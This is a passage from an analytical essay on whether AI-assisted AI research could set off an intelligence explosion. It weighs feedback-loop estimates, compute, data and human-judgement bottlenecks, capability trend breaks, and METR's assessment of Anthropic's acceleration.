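The futurist Ramez Naam has made the best-known public case that the loop is weak. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he claims that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. That corresponds to a G of 0.1 to 0.2, at which AI assistance would eventually speed up growth by only 11% to 25%. A G of 0.56 would more than double the growth rate.

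Naam bases his chart of the loop's strength on the model of Cunningham and colleagues, so his disagreement with their 9% calculation is about the inputs. The budget method with a 10% share gives exactly his range, and the fourfold gain with a one-third weight on labour gives a value within it.

*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises the claims about AI research behind Naam's wider argument. He argues that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short stretches of the research process, that each gain in AI capability should speed up research by less than the one before, and that faster progress will take exponentially more compute and money. He also sees no acceleration in the record so far. He allows that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and he calls for better data.

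The same article describes an economic model by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has become more expensive per unit and that ideas are probably getting harder to find. This gives Naam only limited support, because nearly everyone in the debate accepts that ideas get harder to find, including those who expect an explosion. In the estimates that Chan and colleagues use, β is about 1, yet r is still above 1.

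Some replies to Naam concern how quickly the loop is getting stronger. The loop would have to become five times stronger to reach the threshold, but φ can rise. It is low while AI helps with only part of the work, and full automation with no shortage of chips for experiments could raise it from 0.2 to 1, the fivefold increase needed. Chan and colleagues write that productivity gains haven't reached the threshold yet but that gains from newer systems are likely approaching it. The 9% estimate they rely on is weak evidence that gains are approaching the threshold, because it is based on a survey answer that is probably too high.

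Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, expects the change to be abrupt. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes him comparing AI research to mathematics, where models went from failing at addition to solving a famous open problem within about three years. He argues that in both fields AI can check its answers and practise thousands of times. He adds that AI systems already work at about ten times human speed and don't stop for nights or weekends, so each automated researcher would do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a person.

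The comparison with mathematics is a good reason not to extrapolate a low φ very far. The 50-fold figure describes a one-off increase in labour, so it isn't evidence about the threshold. Mathematics also differs from AI research in how much compute it takes to check an answer. A computer can check a formal proof with little compute, but testing whether a training method works at large scale may require a large training run.

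METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic offers a rough cross-check. *Iron Makes Iron* reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate. If AI had caused the whole increase and growth had already settled at its new level, G would be about 0.5.

### Eight and a half doublings

Chan and colleagues assume full automation and calculate how quickly progress would then accelerate. They leave out limits on compute and data and set φ to 1, so G equals r.

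Averaging Ho and Whitfill's central estimates over the three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each time software quality doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^(1.40 − 1.01), or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. A tenfold rise in the growth rate requires log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5, doublings, which would make the software about 360 times as good as at the start on the same chips.

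The first doubling is assumed to take 4.5 months, based on recent estimates of software progress. Adding up nine doublings, to be safe, gives a total of about 17 months. At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Because the calculation starts at today's pace, it leaves out any immediate jump when millions of AI researchers begin work.

The result is very sensitive to its inputs. The table changes one assumption at a time.

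| Assumption | Doublings until growth is ten times as fast | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | 8.5 | 17 months |
| Software starts at 3x a year | 8.5 | 29 months |
| r = 1.9, with the same β | 3.7 | 9 months |
| r = 1.2, with the same β | 16 | 31 months |
| Same r, but λ = 0.7 | 17 | 32 months |
| Labour has a weight of one third | never | each doubling takes 46% longer |

The value of λ is especially doubtful. It is 1.40, although duplicated work should push it below 1. Publications may have missed some of the effort that was growing alongside them, which could explain the high value. The threshold depends only on the ratio of λ to β, but the speed depends on the difference between them, so someone could accept the estimate of r and still expect the tenfold speed-up to take nearly twice as long.

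Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the link between software quality and the number of researchers is also uncertain. Estimates of r measure how efficiently developers train models, but the size of an AI workforce depends more directly on how efficiently models run, and nobody knows whether research improves both at the same rate. Better models might also be worth more than a proportional increase in the number of AI researchers.

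### The assumption that separates the estimates

All these estimates fit the formula G = r × φ. The first four rows of the table describe AI that does all the research, and the rest describe the loop since 2025.

| Estimate | r | φ | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | probably above 1 | 1 | probably above 1 |
| Chan and colleagues | 1.4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Ho and Whitfill, publications, compute fixed | 1.2–1.9 | 0.33 | 0.4–0.6 |
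| Ho and Whitfill, OpenAI's inputs, compute fixed | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.3 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, fourfold gain | 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Same, with labour at one third | 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Budget method, 10% share | 1 | 0.1–0.2 | 0.1–0.2 |
| Naam | not stated separately | not stated separately | 0.1–0.2 |

The central values of r differ by a factor of two, while φ ranges from 0.1 to 1. Part of the range in φ is the difference between AI that helps with research and AI that does all of it. Most of the rest comes from different assumptions about how much research effort grows when AI labour grows but compute for experiments doesn't. If labour gets the full weight, the present loop is about half as strong as it needs to be to reach the threshold, and full automation takes it past that point. If labour gets a weight of one third, the present loop is as weak as Naam believes, and full automation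 still leaves it at 0.6 or below on the central estimates of r.

Feedback could still be strong despite labour's low weight, because AI researchers can become better as well as more numerous. If each ECI point is worth 15% to 30% more researchers, and multiplying efficiency by e adds 6.5 points, then a 1% efficiency gain is worth about 1% to 2% more researchers through quality alone. If the same gain also cut the compute needed to run each researcher by 1%, effective labour would grow by 2% to 3%, and φ would be between about 0.65 and 1 even with labour's weight at one third. This calculation probably counts some gains twice, since a developer often has to choose between a more capable model and one that needs less compute. But it shows how an r modestly above 1 could be enough for an explosion even when compute is scarce.

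The number of researchers and the amount of compute grew together, so better statistics on past progress won't determine how much labour matters relative to compute. Ho and Whitfill therefore propose experiments. A laboratory could give randomly chosen researchers different compute budgets and compare how much they discover. Other experiments could test whether methods found in small training runs still work in large ones, or vary algorithms and data separately to see how much software progress comes from data. The large-scale tests would need as much compute as a frontier training run, so few organisations could do them.

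Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper options. AI agents could replace people in the randomised trials, or laboratories could ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. A randomised trial that gave some researchers a better model than others would measure the gain per ECI point directly. The budget method still needs the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, which the companies already know and could publish.

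## Checking which inputs could hold the feedback back

If labour has a weight of one third, adding one per cent more researchers raises research effort by a third of a per cent, however many researchers there already are. This relationship is unlikely to hold at every scale. If a laboratory runs a million AI researchers and has chips for ten experiments a day, another million may add almost nothing. Feedback strength can therefore start above 1 and fall below it as another input becomes scarce. It can also rise if the abundant input can replace the scarce one well.

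### Complements and substitutes

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, like gas and electricity for heating a house. They are complements if each is of little use without the other, like buses and bus drivers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

The constant-elasticity production function uses σ to combine inputs into one total. For research labour L (human or AI) and experiment compute E, it is

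R = (w × L^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − w) × E^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Both inputs start at 1, and w is labour's weight. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes L^w × E^(1−w), which is the fixed-weight calculation.

Suppose w is one third, experiment compute stays at 1, and AI labour rises a hundredfold.

- At σ = 0.5, R = 1 / (1/3 × 1/100 + 2/3) = 1.49
- At σ = 1, R = 100^(1/3) = 4.64
- At σ = 2, R = (1/3 × √100 + 2/3)² = 16

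| Research labour | R at σ = 0.5 | R at σ = 1 | R at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.26 | 1.30 |
| 10 | 1.43 | 2.15 | 2.96 |
| 100 | 1.49 | 4.64 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 1.50 | 21.5 | 1,156 |

At σ = 0.5, no amount of labour can raise research effort above 1.5. But doubling labour has almost the same effect in all three columns, so we can't infer which column applies from the modest productivity gains of the past two years.

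The effect on the feedback loop is just as large. If one per cent more algorithmic efficiency provides one per cent more AI labour, research effort rises by φ per cent. φ starts at 0.33 in each column. After the hundredfold increase, it is 0.005 at σ = 0.5, 0.33 at σ = 1, and 0.83 at σ = 2. With returns to research of 1.4, G starts at 0.47 and ends at 0.007, 0.47 and 1.17 for the same values of σ. Even with returns of 3.2, the top of Ho and Whitfill's range for language models, G at σ = 0.5 starts barely above the threshold, at 1.07, and drops to 0.64 once labour has doubled.

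### What the spending of four AI companies can tell

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate σ for AI research. They first assume that AI can fully replace human researchers while the number of chips stays fixed. If σ is above 1, algorithmic efficiency grows explosively whenever the returns to research, r, are above 1. If σ is exactly 1, explosive growth requires r times labour's weight to be above 1. If σ is below 1, it requires discoveries to get easier as efficiency rises, in which case human researchers could set off an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

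The estimate relies on prices. Compute has become much cheaper relative to wages, so a company that wants to keep its costs down will use more compute per employee. How much more depends on σ. If wages double relative to the price of compute, compute per employee should rise fourfold at σ = 2, rise by about 40% at σ = 0.5, and stay the same at σ = 0.

The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. The regressions use 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, although the listed years add up to only 25. Headcounts come from the business database PitchBook and include operations and product staff. Wages come from company accounts where these exist, and otherwise from job adverts, salary websites and news reports. The price of compute is the rental rate of the chips each company was probably using.

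The data on research compute were the weakest. The Information, a technology news site, had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year.

They then fitted two versions of the production function. The raw-compute version combines labour with research compute and gives σ = 2.58, so the inputs look like strong substitutes. The frontier-experiments version replaces research compute with the number of experiments the company could run at the scale of its largest models, and gives σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

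The estimates differ because the two prices moved in opposite directions relative to wages. A unit of compute became much cheaper, and companies bought far more of it per employee, as they would if compute and labour were substitutes. But training runs grew so quickly that a frontier-scale experiment became more expensive. Companies didn't shift towards labour in response, which suggests the inputs are complements.

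Neither version is convincing. In the frontier-experiments version, the fixed ratio means the number of possible experiments never changes, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The ratio also leaves research compute with no independent variation once the regression controls for training compute, so the estimate of σ depends only on how headcount moved with relative prices, which is very indirect evidence about whether clever researchers can manage with fewer experiments.

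The ratio is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. An error of the same size every year wouldn't affect the estimates of σ, but a ratio that changed over time would.

The raw-compute version has better data but fails a basic check. If it were correct, controlling for training compute wouldn't change the estimate, but doing so lowers it from 2.58 to −0.10. The 2.58 estimate also falls to 1.49 (standard error 0.67) with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89, just on the complements side of 1, with a different way of calculating compute prices. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but σ = 1 is plausible in the last two.

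Both versions also treat all labour as equal in quality, and nearly all the data come from before AI systems could do useful research. A σ estimated from companies hiring more people may not apply to AI systems that think faster or better than anyone those companies could have hired.

### Getting more from the same experiments

Tom Davidson discusses the compute objection at length in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. In its simple form, the objection is that machine learning researchers have to run experiments to find out what works, and experiments need chips, so past some point having more AI systems to write the code makes no difference.

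One of Davidson's replies is that researchers could run smaller experiments and choose them better. With abundant labour, a laboratory can think through a hundred ideas, discard the weak ones and design low-compute tests for the rest. If this made each experiment ten times as informative, it would have the same effect as ten times the compute, and the ceiling in the σ = 0.5 example would rise from 1.5 to 15. He also argues that labour can probably replace compute more easily in AI research than estimates from other parts of the economy suggest. He concludes that there is a good chance compute won't slow a software intelligence explosion until its late stages.

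One answer is that better experimental design raises the limit on progress only once. In Whitfill and Wu's equations, a laboratory that can learn what it needs from runs a thousandth the size of its largest model can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. But the condition for an explosion doesn't change if that fraction stays at a thousandth. To change it, AI researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn from ever smaller runs relative to the largest model. Results from small runs could also be misleading, since some of the most important past methods helped mainly at large scale.

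A stronger reply builds on Eth and Davidson's point that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments of a given kind. Both inputs then grow together, so neither becomes scarce and G equals r whatever the value of σ. With returns of 1.4, growth would accelerate even at σ = 0.5.

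This reply fails if experiments have to grow with frontier models. A method that halves the compute needed for a test also halves the compute needed for the largest training run. If the laboratory uses the savings to train a more capable model, its tests have to grow too, and it can run no more frontier-scale experiments than before. Commenters on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* disagree about whether experiments have to grow this way. One expects that the compute needed for relevant experiments has risen along with the largest training runs. Another asks why the necessary scale should change over time if the aim is a fixed milestone such as automated AI research. The size of a laboratory's experiments is partly a choice, since it could stop enlarging its models for a while and use the saved compute for more tests.

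*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* gives a different argument against the view that compute alone sets the pace. It describes a hypothetical laboratory with the same total compute as today's but far fewer researchers and far less time. The post argues that anyone who expects this laboratory to make much less progress should expect one with a huge, fast AI workforce to make correspondingly more.

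The inference may not hold if labour and compute are complements. At σ = 0.5, a hundredfold cut in labour reduces research effort by 97%, but a hundredfold increase raises it by only 49%. Someone can therefore agree that the understaffed laboratory would fail and still expect little from the overstaffed one. But they would have to believe that today's mix of people and chips happens to be near the point where extra labour stops helping.

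Interviewers for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine 30 digital copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast. The interviewers concluded that compute for experiments would probably be a bottleneck. In the worked example, a 900-fold increase in labour with fixed compute raises research effort by 1.5x at σ = 0.5, about 10x at σ = 1 and 114x at σ = 2, so research effort could still increase greatly despite a bottleneck.

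A small episode at OpenAI fits the view that compute is scarce. In August 2026, the company restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to those models in one set of workloads fell by 59%, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that increased work on other models offset about 85% of the decline. Researchers evidently had other uses for the chips, though the figures don't show how valuable those uses were.

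If experiment compute is a true complement to research labour and experiments have to keep up with the frontier, algorithmic efficiency can grow only as fast as the supply of chips allows. Growth would jump when AI labour arrived, then return to roughly its old slope, or fade if companies stopped buying chips. We would see the number of AI systems doing research keep multiplying while the compute needed to reach a fixed capability fell no faster than before.

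### Chips for running the AI researchers

AI systems that do research also need chips. *GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI's July announcement of that model, reports that the share of the company's research compute used for internal coding inference (running AI models to write code) rose a hundredfold in six months. Internal use of AI agents, measured in tokens (the pieces of text that models process), grew about 22-fold over the same period. OpenAI cautions that these numbers measure adoption and don't measure research progress on their own.

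This share can't exceed 100%, so it was at most 1% at the start of the year, before its hundredfold growth. It can grow a hundredfold again only if it is still at or below 1%. By mid-August the median user of coding agents among OpenAI's researchers was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to at least $150,000 and $1.75 million. If usage keeps growing at this pace, it must soon compete with experiments and paying customers for the same chips.

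Efficiency gains ease the limit on inference compute because they let each chip run more AI researchers. OpenAI says that GPT‑5.6 Sol achieved several such gains autonomously. If inference compute is the only shortage, capability growth is therefore more likely to keep a steeper slope than to lose the speed-up, since the AI workforce keeps growing with both chips and efficiency.

How laboratories divide their compute between inference and experiments could also help settle the dispute about σ. Suppose AI researchers become 100 times cheaper to run while experiments cost the same. A laboratory that spends well should change its ratio of inference compute to experiment compute by a factor of 100^(σ−1). At σ = 0.5 the ratio falls to a tenth, because the laboratory moves its savings into experiments. At σ = 2 it rises a hundredfold. The increase in inference's share so far is weak evidence about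 σ, because it mostly reflects AI taking over work from people. If the share keeps rising after AI has taken over that work, labour is replacing experiments. If it levels off and then falls while AI researchers keep getting cheaper, that would suggest the two are complements.

### The time a training run takes

A training run takes time even when chips are plentiful, which sets a minimum for Ord's generation time. Suppose a laboratory releases a new model every year, after nine months of research and a three-month training run. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the cycle shrinks to 3.9 months, and the laboratory completes 3.1 cycles a year. Even if the research took no time, the laboratory would complete only four. As long as each cycle brings the same gain, the growth rate rises to at most four times its old level and stays there.

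A fixed training time therefore allows a steeper slope but prevents continuing acceleration. A laboratory can partly get around this limit by using an efficiency gain to shorten the run instead of training a better model, or by improving a finished model through further post-training or better tools. If training time is holding progress back, the time between major models should stop shrinking even though the research between them keeps getting faster.

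### Training data

Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Some of that progress looks like a one-time gain, such as filtering poor text out of the pretraining data. Post-training data may be easier to expand, because AI systems can help design the practice environments in which models learn by trial and error. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anson Ho and coauthors argued in a 2024 paper that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from each piece of data, in which case data shouldn't become a bottleneck.

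Whether data hold the feedback back depends largely on where they come from. A computer can generate and check programming exercises as quickly as a laboratory can pay for the compute. But evidence about what helps a hospital or a law firm comes largely from people using the models there, and more AI researchers can't make a six-month project finish sooner. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, a 2026 essay, lists such deployment among the things laboratories need to improve their models and justify the cost of training them.

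A data shortage would probably slow progress in some skills but not others. Mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked automatically, could keep improving at the faster rate, while skills that depend on real-world feedback returned to their earlier rate, or stopped improving where no new data arrived. A widening gap between scores on automatically checked tasks and performance on other work would be a sign of this.

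### Human judgement

When most of a process is automated, the remaining part limits how much the whole can speed up. In computing this is known as Amdahl's law. If AI does 95% of the work instantly and people take as long as before on the other 5%, the whole process is at most 20 times as fast. If AI does its 95% ten times as fast, the whole process is only about 6.9 times as fast. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that the last 5% of AI development may consist of taste, creativity, bureaucracy or anything else that takes human time.

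Some direct evidence suggests that judgement is the part still to be automated. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute to tackle the central questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

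Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had spent months on the same questions. R&D World adds that the graders knew machines had written the work, and that members of the core team had publicly said recursive self-improvement is unlikely to happen soon.

OpenAI's data on its own staff show a similar pattern. By mid-August 2026, its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per workday of human labour. But people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote. OpenAI expects its researchers to put more of their effort into the tasks hardest to automate, and expects those tasks to become the important bottlenecks.

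If the human share stops shrinking, research effort settles at a fixed multiple of human effort. Growth then jumps and returns to its old slope, as it does after a single productivity gain. If the share keeps shrinking, growth can stay faster or continue to accelerate. Measuring how often people intervene in tasks of a fixed length, and what share of planning they hand over to agents, would help show which is happening.

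### Growth spurts

AI may also help with only some of the technology. Cunningham and colleagues consider a model whose development needs two processes, such as generating practice answers and learning from them, each with its own efficiency. If the compute costs of the two processes add up, overall efficiency A follows

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose A₁ and A₂ both start at 2, so A is 1, and people improve each threefold a year. AI then raises the improvement in A₂ to ninefold a year but doesn't help with A₁.

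| Year | A₁ | A₂ | Overall A | Growth of A over the year | Gain in A from 1% more A₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | – | 0.50% |
| 1 | 6 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5x | 0.25% |
| 2 | 18 | 162 | 16.2 | 3.6x | 0.10% |
| 3 | 54 | 1,458 | 52.1 | 3.2x | 0.04% |
| 4 | 162 | 13,122 | 160 | 3.1x | 0.01% |

Overall growth rises from 3x to 4.5x in the first year, then falls almost back to 3x by year 4, even though AI is still improving A₂ ninefold a year. By then, the process that AI speeds up needs so few resources that the other one uses nearly all of them. Even if A₂ became infinitely good, A could never exceed A₁. A still ends up about twice as high as it would have been without the speedup.

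If people also stopped improving A₁, growth would almost stop, with A stuck just below 2. Growth would resume once AI started helping with A₁. Progress could then come in spurts, one for each component that AI learns to improve.

Cunningham and colleagues expect larger gains where results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, than in the design of new architectures. Measuring one component can therefore mislead a laboratory about overall progress. To detect a spurt that is about to end, the laboratory could track how its development costs divide between the parts that AI improves and the parts it doesn't.

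### Lambert's "lossy self-improvement"

Machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert combines several of these frictions in *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects. He argues that an explosion needs a closed loop in which each model brings larger gains than the last and nothing is lost along the way. He expects friction to break those conditions, so that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in retrospect. He still accepts that AI is now central to developing new models, and he expected 2026 to feel like a huge step.

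Lambert thinks the research that AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can lower a model's error on a single test, but users may not find the resulting model more useful. In his view, over 90% of the difficulty of post-training lies in gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance, particularly without damaging the model elsewhere. The best researchers make many ideas work together. He also recalls that AutoML, an earlier attempt to automate model design, attracted immense hype during his doctorate but never changed his job.

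His other main argument is that each additional agent helps less. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents at once, but few people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks for agents every day. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. Company politics slows progress somewhat, since people still decide which projects get the chips, though he doesn't consider this a large effect.

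An OpenAI result illustrates the diminishing returns from adding agents. On SEC-Bench Pro, a computer-security test, GPT‑5.6 Sol scored 71.2% in its standard configuration and 74.3% in a mode that runs four agents in parallel by default. A research programme might benefit more from parallel agents because it has more separate parts than a test question.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains why limits on parallel research might matter more in future than in the past. Methods for coordinating researchers have usually improved quickly enough that a shortage of researchers was the more important constraint. If automation multiplies the workforce very rapidly, coordination may not keep up, which would lower λ, the exponent on research effort in the Jones equation. A hundredfold increase in effort speeds up research 25-fold at λ = 0.7 but only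 fourfold at λ = 0.3. Better systems for organising teams of agents would raise λ again.

Lambert's frictions are plausible, but they don't establish his forecast. The feedback calculation already includes some of them. For example, β represents the "complexity brake", a term he quotes from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen for the idea that progress in understanding intelligence makes further progress harder. Friction also doesn't have to return growth to its old slope. If it cut G from 1.2 to 0.6, it would prevent a self-sustaining acceleration, but growth would still settle at 2.5 times its old rate for as long as people and chips kept increasing. Whether progress looks linear also depends on the scale.

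His argument gives a reason to expect feedback to weaken as the number of agents grows. A laboratory could test this by giving teams of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents similar research problems and the same compute for experiments, then comparing how much each team improves the model.

### Paying for the outside inputs

A steeper slope lasts only while outside inputs keep growing, so the bottleneck most likely to stop growth is a lack of money, power or permission to build. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explaining that he couldn't commit to buying $1 trillion of compute a year for 2027 because the company would go bankrupt if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues report that at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026.

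A slowdown in compute growth would be a useful test of the feedback loop. If gains in algorithmic efficiency slowed too, the earlier speed-up depended on outside inputs. If they kept accelerating for several years, the objection that compute limits the feedback would be much harder to defend.

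## Reading the record for a change of slope or of shape

Training compute is still growing about fivefold a year, so nobody has yet seen what algorithmic progress does when compute growth slows. For now, the best evidence comes from capability scores over time. If scores began to rise faster at some point, an analyst still has to find out why, because many possible causes don't involve AI improving itself.

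### How to test for a break

The simplest description of a series of scores is a straight line. The main rival is a pair of lines that meet at a breakpoint:

score = a + b × t + d × max(0, t − t₀)

Here t is time in years, a is the starting score, t₀ is the date of the break, b is the rate before the break in points a year, and d is the change in the rate. The last term is zero until the break and grows steadily afterwards. Squaring max(0, t − t₀) gives another competing model, in which the rate keeps rising after t₀ instead of stepping up once.

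Both alternative curves fit past scores at least as well as the straight line because they have two extra adjustable parameters. Epoch AI therefore compares curves by how well they predict scores it left out of the fit. It applied this test to four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks.

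When a suspected break is recent, the estimated change in slope depends heavily on the choice of breakpoint. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives an example from April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and published growth rates on its own version of the ECI. The rate rose 1.86-fold, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28-fold, from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, with the break at the next model, Opus 4.6.

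The larger figure depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview, which came out two months after Opus 4.6 and scored about eight points higher. One high score just after a breakpoint could mean that progress has permanently sped up, or that scores jumped once and will go on rising at the old rate. Scores from later models are needed to tell which.

### The faster ECI trend since 2024

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The later rate was about 15 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 8. An update with data to September 2026 gives 14 points a year since September 2024. The frontier sped up once and then stayed close to a straight line for two years, which is consistent with a change of slope.

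Self-improvement is an unlikely cause, mainly because of the timing. Cunningham and colleagues set the productivity gain from AI at zero as late as February 2025, ten months after the break. Epoch AI instead links the acceleration to reasoning models, which are trained with a method that people developed.

The frontier rate stayed at 14 or 15 points while AI took on much more of the work of AI research between early 2025 and September 2026. The rate should have climbed if the feedback had been well above the threshold throughout.

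This is weaker evidence against a slope change caused by AI, because nobody knows how fast the frontier would have moved without AI's help. If the gains from scaling up reinforcement learning have begun to run out, as *METR Time Horizons* predicted, help from AI could have made up for the loss and kept the line straight.

### What time horizons add

METR's time horizons have also grown faster. In January 2026 METR estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024 (about 4.1 times a year), compared with about every seven months over 2019–2025 (about 1.7 times a year). At Epoch AI's original exchange rate of five ECI points per doubling, the faster rate would correspond to about 20 points a year, more than the ECI has gained. The difference could come from especially fast progress in software tasks, or from horizons bending upward, as they should when models approach human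 reliability.

Individual measurements are too imprecise to reveal a small change in the trend. Thomas Kwa (METR, 2026) gives the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 as 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is about eleven times the bottom. The horizon would take about ten months to grow that much at one doubling every 89 days.

The problem got worse with the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. Understanding AI explains that it solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so it was difficult to put an upper bound on its ability. The apparent acceleration in early 2026 could therefore be a statistical artefact. METR later estimated that Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours and warned that measurements above that level are unreliable with its current tasks. Those tasks would not show a bend in the trend after spring 2026.

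The 80% horizon gives less reason to suspect an acceleration. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend at 50% success, well within the error range, and on or slightly below it at 80%. *METR Time Horizons* describes the whole 80% series as stagnation after GPT-4, then a spurt of rapid improvement as companies scaled up reinforcement learning, then a return to the earlier slope after OpenAI's o3 model.

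### METR's access to Anthropic

Outsiders usually learn a model's scores when a company releases it, and by then the company's researchers may have used it for months. If AI is speeding up research, the effect should therefore appear first in unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the first outside study to draw on a wide range of data about such models.

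METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi reproduces METR's list of what it could examine. The list covers benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute, headcount, code output, spending on AI agents and staff surveys. METR also interviewed about fifteen staff members. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

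METR worked from records and didn't test the unreleased models itself. It could place them on the same timeline as the public models by using the day each model became available to most Anthropic employees (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Three recent models, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 in the assessment, finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

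thezvi points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. According to Brinsa, adding the latest internal models strengthened the case that the trend itself had shifted.

### The estimate of 1.9

METR measured progress on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores have grown at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This estimate is close to the lower of Anthropic's two figures from April, which suggests that the 4.28-fold increase came mostly from starting the new trend line just before one very good model.

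Brinsa notes that the interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. It also leaves out uncertainty about how task difficulty is distributed. Changing that assumption gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. If the starting rate is 15 points a year, an estimate of 1.1 would raise it to 16.5, which would be hard to notice, while 2.9 would raise it to 43.5.

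Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier progress may look smaller than it was, which would exaggerate the later increase, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. The lower estimate is also easier to reconcile with Epoch AI's steady public frontier.

METR's overall conclusion is a separate judgement that also draws on interviews and unpublished data. Most of the staff on the project think that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

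Many people had expected less acceleration. METR explains that a marked acceleration would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and depends on compute, so other inputs would probably have to grow remarkably fast (reproduced in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*). According to thezvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. *METR Time Horizons* included a guess that AI would double the pace of research at AI companies in about early 2028.

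According to METR's executive summary, the estimate could be too high because AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. It could be too low because AECI has sometimes understated gains in real-world usefulness. METR adds that some growth rates appear to have risen further recently. That would be some of the most direct evidence for a change of shape, but the summary doesn't identify the rates.

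### How much of the increase AI caused

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It had Anthropic's compute figures, and the increase needed would have been hard to miss. Multiplying a rate of 15 points a year by 1.9 adds 13.5 points a year. If each factor of e in compute brings 6.5 points, Anthropic would have had to raise the growth of its training compute from 4.5x to about 36x a year. At 4 points per factor, it would have needed about 130x a year.

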